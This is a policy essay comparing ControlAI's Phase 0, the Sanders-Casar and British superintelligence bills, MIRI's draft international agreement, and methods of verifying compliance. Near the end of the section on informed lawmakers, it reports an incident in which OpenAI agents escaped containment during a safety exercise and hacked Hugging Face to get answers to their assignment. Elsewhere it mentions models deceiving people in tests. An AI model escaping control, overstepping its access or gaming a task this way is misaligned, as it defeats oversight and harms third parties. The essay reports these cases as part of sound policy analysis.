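The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government. Most of the plans use the term AGI for a system that only matches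 people across a broad range. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar instead describes superintelligence as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off. Many people would agree to ban that, but fewer might agree to ban any system that performs as well as a person at a wide range of tasks, even one that stays under control.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Existing models already deceive people in tests, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the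 bill would ban. Casar had already said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. The remedy in the summary, supervised removal of dangerous capabilities, is less drastic than withdrawal, but it requires developers to remove deception from a model, which nobody has yet done reliably.

The pause would last until the agency, a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, is running and has rules and a review process. After that, companies would submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public, similar to the licences of Phase 0. But the pause could end once rules exist, whereas ControlAI wants its halt to last at least 20 years. A president who disliked the pause could end it early by staffing the department quickly and having it write weak rules. Only the permanent ban would then resemble a halt, and its force would depend on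 how the same department interpreted the definition.

The American bill seems narrower than Phase 0 on self-improvement. A ban on systems that can modify their own functions doesn't obviously cover a model that helps engineers build its successor, which is the case ControlAI cares most about. The summary also gives no compute threshold.

Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." The United States would also pursue international agreements against superintelligence and use export controls to prevent its development abroad. The domestic rules would not depend on such an agreement, and Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere object to this.

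### The British bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI wrote the text with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

ControlAI's draft bill defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition requires no measure of intelligence, and a chatbot is unlikely to be mistaken for such a system. But prosecutors could hardly prove that a system meets the definition until the system exists, and by then a law would be of little use. The bill therefore depends mainly on its rules about precursors, which it groups into resources, skills and research aims.

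A minister would designate important suppliers of compute, who would have to record how much each customer gets and, if they know, what it is for. Any supplier who suspects that a customer is breaking the law would have to report it. The minister would also prescribe precautions that developers must take against improving an AI system's ability to hack, manipulate people into serious harm, acquire large amounts of money or develop dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. A system has one of these abilities only if it can use it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions such as filtering training data and not rewarding the behaviour in training. The law would also forbid research aimed at automating AI research.

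Under the bill, anyone who deliberately or recklessly works on superintelligence could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts would normally have to order the model's weights destroyed. The same penalties would apply to intentional automated AI research, even if it never comes near superintelligence. The bill would also bind the Crown, so the British state couldn't run its own secret project.

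The bill's recklessness offence is the part that would affect ordinary developers. If their work materially improves one of the listed skills, the law presumes a substantial risk that they were helping to bring about superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developers ignored or accepted this risk when a reasonable person wouldn't have. Better programming ability tends to bring better hacking ability, so most new general-purpose models might trigger the presumption. A security company is also exposed if it trains a model to break into its clients' systems so that they can repair the flaws, because it is improving a listed skill on purpose, and the bill says that beneficial intentions are no defence to the deliberate offence.

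Developers would have to make a safety case under Phase 0, but the bill would only require them to follow prescribed steps. That rule is easier to obey and enforce, but compliance shows less about whether the finished model is safe.

| | Phase 0 | American bill | British bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | AI that can overcome the British state's security and government bodies |
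| AI that improves AI | Banned for "found systems" | Systems that can modify their own functions banned | Automated AI research a crime |
| Permission | Licences for large training runs, data centres and products | A plan before development and approval before release | Prescribed precautions and records of who uses compute |
| Enforcement | A national regulator | A new federal department | A government minister and the courts |
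| Longest prison term | Not specified | 20 years | Life |
| Other countries | Left mostly to Phase 1 | Agreements and export controls | Progress towards an international ban |

Most of the leading developers are American, so a British ban would stop only part of the world's work on superintelligence. Its supporters mostly defend it as a diplomatic first move. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, argues that Britain is well placed to lead because it held the first AI safety summit and founded the first government institute for AI safety. Sobel, writing for PoliticsHome, added that a ban would serve Britain's own interests, because nobody could control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, and it would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. If that is true, Britain gives up nothing of value by going first, but a government that thinks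 superintelligence might be controllable would see the ban as a sacrifice.

### Where governments and companies stand

The British government rejected the bill at once. It had told the Lords in January 2026 that people still debate what superintelligence is and whether it is achievable, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). When asked about AI legislation in July, ministers pointed to a planned bill on regulation for growth, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On the day Sobel introduced the ban, Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the government was exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

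A written answer later that month said much the same more politely. Lord Goldsmith, who had signed the letter to Burnham, had asked what the government was discussing with other countries about the dangers of superintelligence. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), acknowledged serious risks and described joint research and information-sharing, but did not mention a ban or a treaty. By October the government still couldn't agree on how far its AI rules should go or which risks they should address, as Breese reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

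The bill has very little chance of becoming law without ministers' support. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law but doesn't guarantee further debate. The second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, was scheduled for 13 November 2026, but backbench bills often reach such a date without being debated. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law, because they lack parliamentary time and government support. An earlier, milder bill followed the usual pattern, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) lists nothing after its first reading in the Lords in March 2025.

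The American bill has the same problem and less time. Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a petition asking for more sponsors, lists it as H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, so Sanders and Casar will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. Cappelletti, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. One of those weaker bills would have required developers of advanced AI to join a federal testing programme before deployment. It went to a committee in September 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. Sanders's proposal to stop the construction of data centres also went to a committee, in March 2026, according to U.S. Senate's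 *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

President Trump opposes the whole approach. In September he told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and he rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. He sounded milder in early November, when he told reporters he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026). If he vetoed a ban, overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber of Congress.

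It is less clear where the leading AI companies stand. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have all called for more government oversight, which puts them at odds with Trump. OpenAI has gone further and proposed that laboratories agree on limits to AI's capabilities. Both measures would let the companies continue under conditions, whereas the Sanders bill would make them stop. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company.

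*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the bill as a way to hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their promises to halt or pause if their technology outran their safeguards. This overstates how closely the bill matches those promises, because each company would have assessed that condition itself, while the bill would take that decision away from the companies.

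### What the polls measure

Public opinion looks much more favourable than either government. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll that came closer to ControlAI's main worry, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

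These answers measure concern, but not whether people would accept the drawbacks of acting on it. A person can be somewhat concerned about human survival and still not want to lose an AI assistant, delay new medicines or see China continue alone. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might be satisfied with compulsory testing. To learn whether people would support a ban despite its drawbacks, a pollster would have to name them, preferably one at a time, and ask how much the issue matters to respondents compared with wages or health care. People might well still support a ban when asked this way, because most of what a ban on superintelligence would take away doesn't exist yet, and people rarely miss a product they have never used. Phase 0 would be harder to win support for because its rules apply to products already on sale.

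Some of the concern is unrelated to superintelligence. Cappelletti cites another AP-NORC poll, conducted with the University of Chicago, in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier. A politician could respond to those voters by regulating where companies build data centres and how much water they use, without limiting what the models can do.

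So the polls probably show that an American lawmaker could support a ban without losing many votes, but not that opposing one would lose any. A reluctant majority of lawmakers moves when opposition would lose them votes. Likely candidates for president in 2028 have so far responded to public concern with milder proposals. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, for example, signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

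### Whether informed lawmakers are enough

In less than two years, ControlAI, a small organisation, went from its first briefings to a bill in Parliament and a letter supporting it from more than 70 lawmakers. This suggests that many policy experts were wrong to assume politicians would dismiss talk of extinction as science fiction.

The theory has more trouble explaining what happened after people were informed. ControlAI had briefed the British prime minister's office and given it a full draft bill. The government also has the AI Security Institute, whose staff test the most advanced models. Few governments can have been better informed, and this one still declined. Trump has certainly heard of superintelligence too, but he wants to use the word for AI in general and treats it as a prize. The heads of the AI companies have known the arguments for years. Ignorance may explain why most backbenchers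 hadn't taken a position, but it doesn't explain the decisions of the people who can pass or block a ban. They weigh the risk against economic growth, military advantage and the fear that a rival will continue, and a briefing on the risk changes only one side of that calculation.

ControlAI could answer that fewer than one British lawmaker in ten has signed, so nobody has yet tried the plan at full scale, and that governments often refuse a proposal for years before adopting it. The Big Ask gives this some support. But the climate campaigners could accept a law with distant targets and tighten it later. ControlAI has less room to do that, because it thinks superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and its Phase 0 rules are supposed to work as a set. The narrower security measures that the British government is considering, or a power to shut down data centres, look much more achievable than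 a ban. They wouldn't start a halt, but they would help a government that later wanted one.

A more pessimistic view is that only a serious incident would bring a binding ban, and that campaigners can only have a good text ready when it happens. The American bill gives this view some support. Its sponsors relied heavily on an incident that became public in July 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) also describes it. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find answers to their assignment. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Within about two months a senator had proposed a ban, but the bill went no further than others of its kind, so an incident of that size evidently isn't enough. A larger one might be, though legislators could also respond with a narrow law against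 whatever had just gone wrong, such as one requiring stricter containment during tests. And if the plans are right about the danger, waiting for a larger incident is a terrible strategy, because the one that persuades a legislature may also be irreversible.

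## From national bans to an international agreement

A national ban leaves developers in every other country free to continue. The most detailed proposal for binding those countries too is MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues. It has fifteen articles, a commentary on each, and a six-stage scenario for reaching the agreement. Scher and colleagues describe the agreement's numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise. They believe the agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that governments don't yet want to. They repeated both points in the version published in July 2026.

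### What members would agree to

The United States and China would begin as the only members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so either could veto any change. Other countries could join the agreement, but they would get a seat only if the Council chose to expand. A technical body under the Council would track chips and training runs and propose new thresholds. Its director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

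An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would have given more countries a vote. It appeared on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and proposed a central agency with a 15-seat council that would decide mostly by majority vote. Two governments can probably reach a deal faster than fifteen. But under the newer version, France or India would have to accept limits on its AI industry that it couldn't vote on, and Scher and colleagues recognise that powerful countries will join only if membership serves their interests.

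Members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval in advance. The developer would have to show its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. The run could use only training methods on an approved list, so that developers couldn't exploit discoveries made illegally. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

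Different rules apply to models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights of many of them, which can't be recalled. People could therefore keep using these models but would not be allowed to train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

Inspectors can enforce the training limits only if they know where the chips are. Any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed, in a low-precision format that doubles their pace, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in two years. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore be used to exceed the lower threshold, but reaching the higher one would be impractical. Large data centres could stay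 where they are, while owners of smaller clusters above this limit would have to move their chips to a monitored site. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely.

Authorities would look for the largest clusters first:

| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
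| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadline is roughly when a cluster of that size would finish a forbidden run started on the first day. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish one in an afternoon, so governments would need to find those sites, and preferably have inspectors there, before the agreement took effect. The schedule also conflicts with Article V, which gives members 120 days to gather every covered cluster into declared sites, while the appendix puts the search for the smallest ones at two years.

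Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site. A factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Members would also restrict research that could undermine the training limits. The restrictions would cover training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to build, methods for training outside monitored sites, better AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. The technical body would decide what research members must ban and what could continue under supervision. Nobody in a member country could fund, teach, publish or host banned research. This goes well beyond Phase 0, which bars AI systems, but not people, from improving AI.

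Most ordinary uses of AI would continue. Companies could keep running existing models for customers, and researchers could build specialised systems for purposes such as drug discovery. The technical body could allow some specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars, to exceed 10^24 FLOP. Allowing these uses is probably the agreement's most politically attractive feature, because few voters would lose a product they already use.

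But it depends on existing models being unable to do much AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues thought this was still roughly true in August 2025. They also wrote that once a model can automate much of AI development, governments must control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. Laboratories now rely on AI for coding and research, so by MIRI's own reasoning, inspectors would probably have to check what people do with finished models. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult that would be.

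### From first steps to a full agreement

Scher and colleagues list measures that governments and others could begin today. To prepare for an agreement, governments would find out where AI chips are, study smuggling routes and fund chips with built-in controls that can report what they are computing. American and Chinese officials would set up hotlines and work on common standards for models that might help people make biological weapons. Neither country would build secret data centres. To build expertise, governments and private groups would train specialists, pay for research on testing models, and run trial inspections with satellite data. The American government would get private briefings from AI companies on important advances, create a team to assess new models, and plan for emergencies.

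None of these measures stops anyone from training a model, and a government that rejects a halt could still want most of them. But one of them, MIRI's proposal to keep advanced chip production in a small group of countries, makes monitoring easier and could make an agreement harder to reach. If China isn't in that group, it has a strong reason to build its own supply chain, which would make monitoring harder later.

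The six stages start from there. Scher and colleagues present them as a hypothetical scenario and list what happens in each, but mostly don't say what would allow the next stage to begin. Readers have to infer that from what each stage needs.

Stage One needs only two leaders who see some advantage in a joint statement. They would promise not to use AI for certain purposes and not to be the first to use it in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Each country would also start tracking its own chips and AI research, disclosing a little of what it found, and researching inspection methods. The tracking probably matters more than the promises, because a government that doesn't know where its own chips are can't declare them later.

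In Stage Two, each of the two governments would confidentially tell the other once a year what its most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware they use, and where its data centres are. Each would also give notice of major training runs. For this to work, officials need secure channels, companies have to share their plans with their own government, and the two sides must agree on which runs count as major. Even this stage takes a fair amount of trust, because a rival could exploit the information, and the locations of data centres would help an enemy choose targets. If the exchange succeeds, each government can check the other's disclosures against its own intelligence and learn whether the other tends to tell the truth.

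In Stage Three, the two countries would negotiate the training ban, the gathering of chips and the research restrictions, and test ways to check how chips are being used. This is the hardest transition in the scenario. Two countries in a race may still share information to avoid a war, so success in the first two stages wouldn't show that either wants to stop. To stop, both governments would have to decide that superintelligence is a greater danger to them than losing the race.

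Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the agreement to the defensive coalitions that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison is useful, but an advancing army is much easier to see than superintelligence, which is still a forecast that many officials dispute. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter guide to the agreement from May 2026, suggests that a crisis or near miss, public pressure, or a better understanding of the danger among policymakers might change their minds. ControlAI's briefings are meant to improve that understanding.

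The full agreement takes effect in Stage Four. By then the inspection methods must work, and each country needs an agency with the power to punish banned research. National bans could help, since a country that had already passed one would have some of these inspection and enforcement systems in place. Governments should also know where their clusters of more than 1,000 H100s are and have sites ready to receive chips. In Stages Five and Six, countries would use the halt to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then build it safely, which they can do only if the halt lasts.

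The first three stages do not slow development. The START treaty, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. An AI agreement that took as long would come into force after 2033, the latest median date that Scher and colleagues cite for AI taking over AI research. The commentary at If Anyone Builds It similarly advises against smaller first steps, because the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. The stages are therefore a political compromise that some people at MIRI would rather not make.

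### Countries that stay out

If one developer anywhere endangers everyone, any country outside the agreement could cause it to fail. MIRI also worries about less direct harm. Researchers could move to such a country, members could secretly run projects there, and its firms could undercut firms that have to follow the agreement's rules. The disadvantaged firms would lobby their governments not to join.

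The main incentive to join is access to AI. Members could buy chips and use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes. Poorer members would get technical help, and the United States and China would pay for much of the early monitoring. Countries outside the coalition would get neither AI chips nor the machines that make them. Members could refuse to import those countries' AI services, impose sanctions and visa bans, and arrest researchers who had moved abroad to do banned work. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human similarly combines export controls for outsiders with technical support for members.

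Chip controls are probably the strongest of these tools because so few companies can make advanced chips. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only source of the machines that print the finest circuits. If the United States, China and their close allies cooperated, an outsider could hardly produce a leading chip, and its existing chips would gradually wear out. Taiwan's disputed status makes it hard for Taiwan to sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan accepts international inspections through an arrangement with the United States without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

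MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that defy such rules. North Korea is a discouraging example, since it built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived that failure, but on MIRI's premises a single failure would defeat this agreement. The better argument is that a modern chip industry is much harder to copy than a nuclear weapons programme, so a poor and isolated country would have more trouble getting the chips it needs.

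These tools would be much less effective against the United States and China, the two countries the agreement can't work without. Each already has large numbers of chips and strong laboratories, and China is building its own supply chain.

### Whether one country should stop first

MIRI thinks a halt by the leading country alone would most likely not be enough. It expected an American pause to gain six months, but that margin may have shrunk since 2025. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap could be larger than this, because the leading laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released.

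*A Narrow Path* would have each country act at once and coordinate afterwards. The treaty that Miotti and Wasil drafted in 2023 requires agreement first, but only between two countries. It would take effect 60 days after the second country ratified it, and the two needn't be the United States and China. Each member would immediately ban systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, regulate those above 10^21 FLOP, and report its large concentrations of chips. Members would report suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council and meet every year to review the threshold. But the treaty has no export controls or penalties for countries that stay out. If Britain and Canada were the first to ratify, they would be bound by the ban while the leading laboratories carried on elsewhere.

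The 2023 treaty is also stricter about existing models than MIRI's agreement. It bans possession and use above the threshold, so members would have to give up models that they could keep running under MIRI's agreement.

| Plan | Who halts first | Existing models above the threshold | Countries that stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, 2023 (Miotti and Wasil) | Any two countries that ratify | Banned | No penalties |
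| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Each country, without waiting | National regulators decide | Left mostly to Phase 1 |
| MIRI's agreement, 2025 (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China, together | Use allowed, further training limited | Chip controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |

The better approach depends largely on the country. Britain has little to lose by stopping first, but an American halt would matter much more, and its effect on China is hard to predict. If the Chinese government is racing mainly because it fears an American superintelligence, an American halt removes its main reason to continue. If it wants superintelligence for itself, the halt gives it time to catch up, and the United States has already given up what it could have traded for a Chinese halt.

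A conditional law could avoid some of this risk. The United States could pass a ban that takes effect only when China adopts an equivalent one, and set up the regulator and chip register in the meantime. ControlAI's domestic work could then start immediately, and neither country would have to stop alone. But development would continue until China adopted its ban, which is the delay ControlAI wants to avoid. Neither the Sanders bill nor the British one includes such a condition.

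### Thresholds, research, liberty and force

An obvious objection to MIRI's agreement is that it would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, although existing models trained with more compute haven't caused a catastrophe. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A run at the limit would cost only about a million dollars. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, so the world should stop well short of any plausible danger. MIRI also expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, by which time better methods would produce more capable models with the same compute.

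This uncertainty is a good reason to set the limit low, but it could justify 10^23 FLOP as well as 10^24, and MIRI says it isn't attached to the exact figure. One reader of MIRI's post thought superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100. No government could police that, so the reader wanted a plan that wouldn't require it. If the reader is right about the compute, no training limit can prevent superintelligence, so preventing it depends entirely on stopping people from discovering the method.

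That is partly why MIRI's plan would restrict research. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop steady progress from undermining the thresholds. They worry even more about sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need very little compute. Scher and colleagues expect the restrictions to fall mainly on a small group, since the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers.

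The restrictions could also slow the safety research that the halt is supposed to make time for. Many methods that make a model more obedient also make it more useful, and the technical body would have to decide which of them count as banned improvements. It could allow exceptions for safety evaluations, but most safety researchers would be limited to models about as capable as today's. This would be a serious loss if stronger AI could help with safety research. The AI2040 roadmap predicts that it could, but MIRI doubts it.

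Restricting research also means monitoring researchers, which officials could do by interviewing them, tracking where former AI developers work, and placing auditors in some organisations. In the United States, a ban on publishing or teaching certain methods would face a challenge under the First Amendment. The closest precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law is constitutional.

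Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse for liberty. Without an agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, and others would have few ways to stop them from keeping power permanently. They also suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control to prevent abuse. This answer is fairly strong if superintelligence is likely within a few years, but someone who thinks it is decades away would see definite surveillance in exchange for a speculative benefit. The proposed safeguards seem weakest in China, where researchers have little chance of challenging the state in court and the agreement would give the government an internationally approved reason to monitor them.

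The most dangerous part of the agreement may be that it lets members use force. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, a member could sabotage a superintelligence project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Other members would promise not to treat this as aggression, but a country outside the agreement would have made no such promise. If that country had nuclear weapons, a strike on its data centre could start a nuclear war.

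Scher and colleagues reply that states will act against a threat to their survival whether or not a treaty allows it, and that clear rules make deterrence more credible. The attacker would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it couldn't annex territory. MIRI adds that inspections and a procedure for disputes would give governments alternatives to war. These rules would probably help if everyone agreed on the facts, but a member can act on evidence that it finds credible, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. Since the Council works by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 only as evidence that governments can take such measures, not that the measures would work here.

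### The opening step in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China took a step that resembles the beginning of MIRI's scenario. Their officials discussed AI during trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had launched, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported.

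The dialogue's American name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", makes it sound closer to MIRI's agenda than it is. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) says that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government's statement uses only "AI".

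The incident channel resembles the hotlines on MIRI's list of first steps and the secure channels of Stage Two. But the two governments' statements on the dialogue include neither the promises of Stage One, such as a pledge on cyberattacks, nor any exchange of information about chips and training runs. So the two countries now have a way to talk, which would be valuable after a serious incident, but neither has accepted a limit on its AI development. Trump's opposition to strict regulation makes an early move to Stage Three very unlikely.

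The terms of MIRI's agreement may also be harder for the United States to accept than for China. The United States would give up its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues admit, and would have to relax its controls on chip exports, because sales between members would normally be approved. China would gain legal access to better chips, though only under inspection. A Chinese leader who doubted that China could win the race might welcome these terms, but an American president who expected to win would see little reason to offer them.

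Smuggled chips are another obstacle. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include those chips, which would reveal how badly American export controls had failed. The United States might have to promise not to punish the chips' owners. Otherwise the owners would have good reason to keep the chips hidden, and the first exchange of information would leave each side more suspicious of the other.

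## Keeping states inside the agreement

*A Narrow Path* proposes international institutions in Phase 1 to keep the national halts of Phase 0 from collapsing. These institutions would have to withstand rivalry between states and secret AI development by states or private groups.

### What Phase 1 adds

Phase 1 starts with non-proliferation, which means limiting how many countries and groups have the most dangerous AI systems. Miotti gave two reasons for this on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. Each additional holder adds to the risk of misuse or an accident, and a government that has accepted limits will ask why it should keep to them while other countries get hold of what it gave up. For the same reasons, Miotti thinks nobody should release the weights of a model above a certain level of danger.

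The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weaker precedent for Phase 1 than it looks. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* describes the treaty as roughly an arrangement in which the nuclear states keep their weapons and try to stop everyone else from getting any. The treaty preserved the nuclear states' advantage, so they had a selfish reason to police it. Phase 1 is fairer, because the United States and China would have to halt development too, but the leading AI powers would not have that reason to enforce it.

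Miotti models the main new body, the International AI Safety Commission, on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. The Commission would track stocks of computing power and check that every member has a licensing system and enforces the Phase 0 rules. Members would also monitor each other, so a government that distrusted the Commission could still rely on its own intelligence services. Violators would face sanctions. States would have a reason to join because members would share in the results of GUARD, the joint laboratory.

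Miotti argues that this can work because governments have done similar things before. They set up the IAEA, agreed a convention banning biological weapons and, in many countries, quickly banned human cloning. Miotti admits that states sometimes break such agreements. The biological weapons ban is a particularly awkward precedent, because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Countries with nuclear weapons also had little need for biological ones, and it is hard to see how being first to clone people would have let a country dominate the others. By contrast, a government that expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power has no substitute for it.

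Someone also has to decide whether a member has broken the rules. If inspectors find a thousand chips missing, the cause could be theft, bad bookkeeping or a secret project. Miotti didn't explain on the podcast who would rule on a case like this. The treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website has one article on resolving disputes and another on the protective actions members may take.

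An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, proposes settling more of this beforehand. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would have to keep records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. A jointly run secretariat would compare selected records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if they didn't match. The two sides would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one. They could still disagree about the facts, but this seems better than waiting to define a breach until there is an accusation, when the accused has every reason to dispute the definition.

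### What inspectors could check today

Miotti thinks governments should set up the institutions without waiting for better technology. If necessary, inspectors could visit in person. Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* puts more weight on the technology. It argues that nuclear rivals couldn't trust each other's promises until they had ways to check them, and that someone still has to build the equivalent for AI.

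Existing verification methods are good at finding large data centres but much worse at showing what happens inside them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the main options. Chip makers and sellers could report every transfer, and cloud providers could report how much compute each customer uses. Governments could look for undeclared sites with satellites, infrared images and electricity records, and trace hardware through customs and financial data. Inspectors could visit sites routinely, or at short notice after an accusation.

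| Source of evidence | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and transfer records | Where chips officially went | Smuggled chips | Usable now, with large gaps |
| Satellites, heat and electricity use | That a large data centre exists | What it is computing | Usable now |
| Cloud providers' reports | How much compute each customer uses | False reports | Needs national laws |
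| Inspectors | What hardware is at a site | Work between visits | Needs an agreement on access |
| Mechanisms in chips | Whether a training run is authorised, and its size | Chips without the mechanism | Still in development |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the precedent for inspections after an accusation. Its members can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared retaliation, or embarrassment if inspectors found nothing. The right to demand an inspection is therefore weaker protection than it appears, and routine visits that nobody has to request are probably more useful.

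An interactive tool from Uppsala University (2026) compares arms control treaties by scoring the strength of their verification from 0 to 100. The score depends on how many methods a treaty uses, how much access inspectors get and how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover. It also reflects whether a third party or the members do the checking, and whether the inspected state can delay or refuse a visit. Users can change the ranking by adjusting the weight of each factor, so the scores depend partly on judgement.

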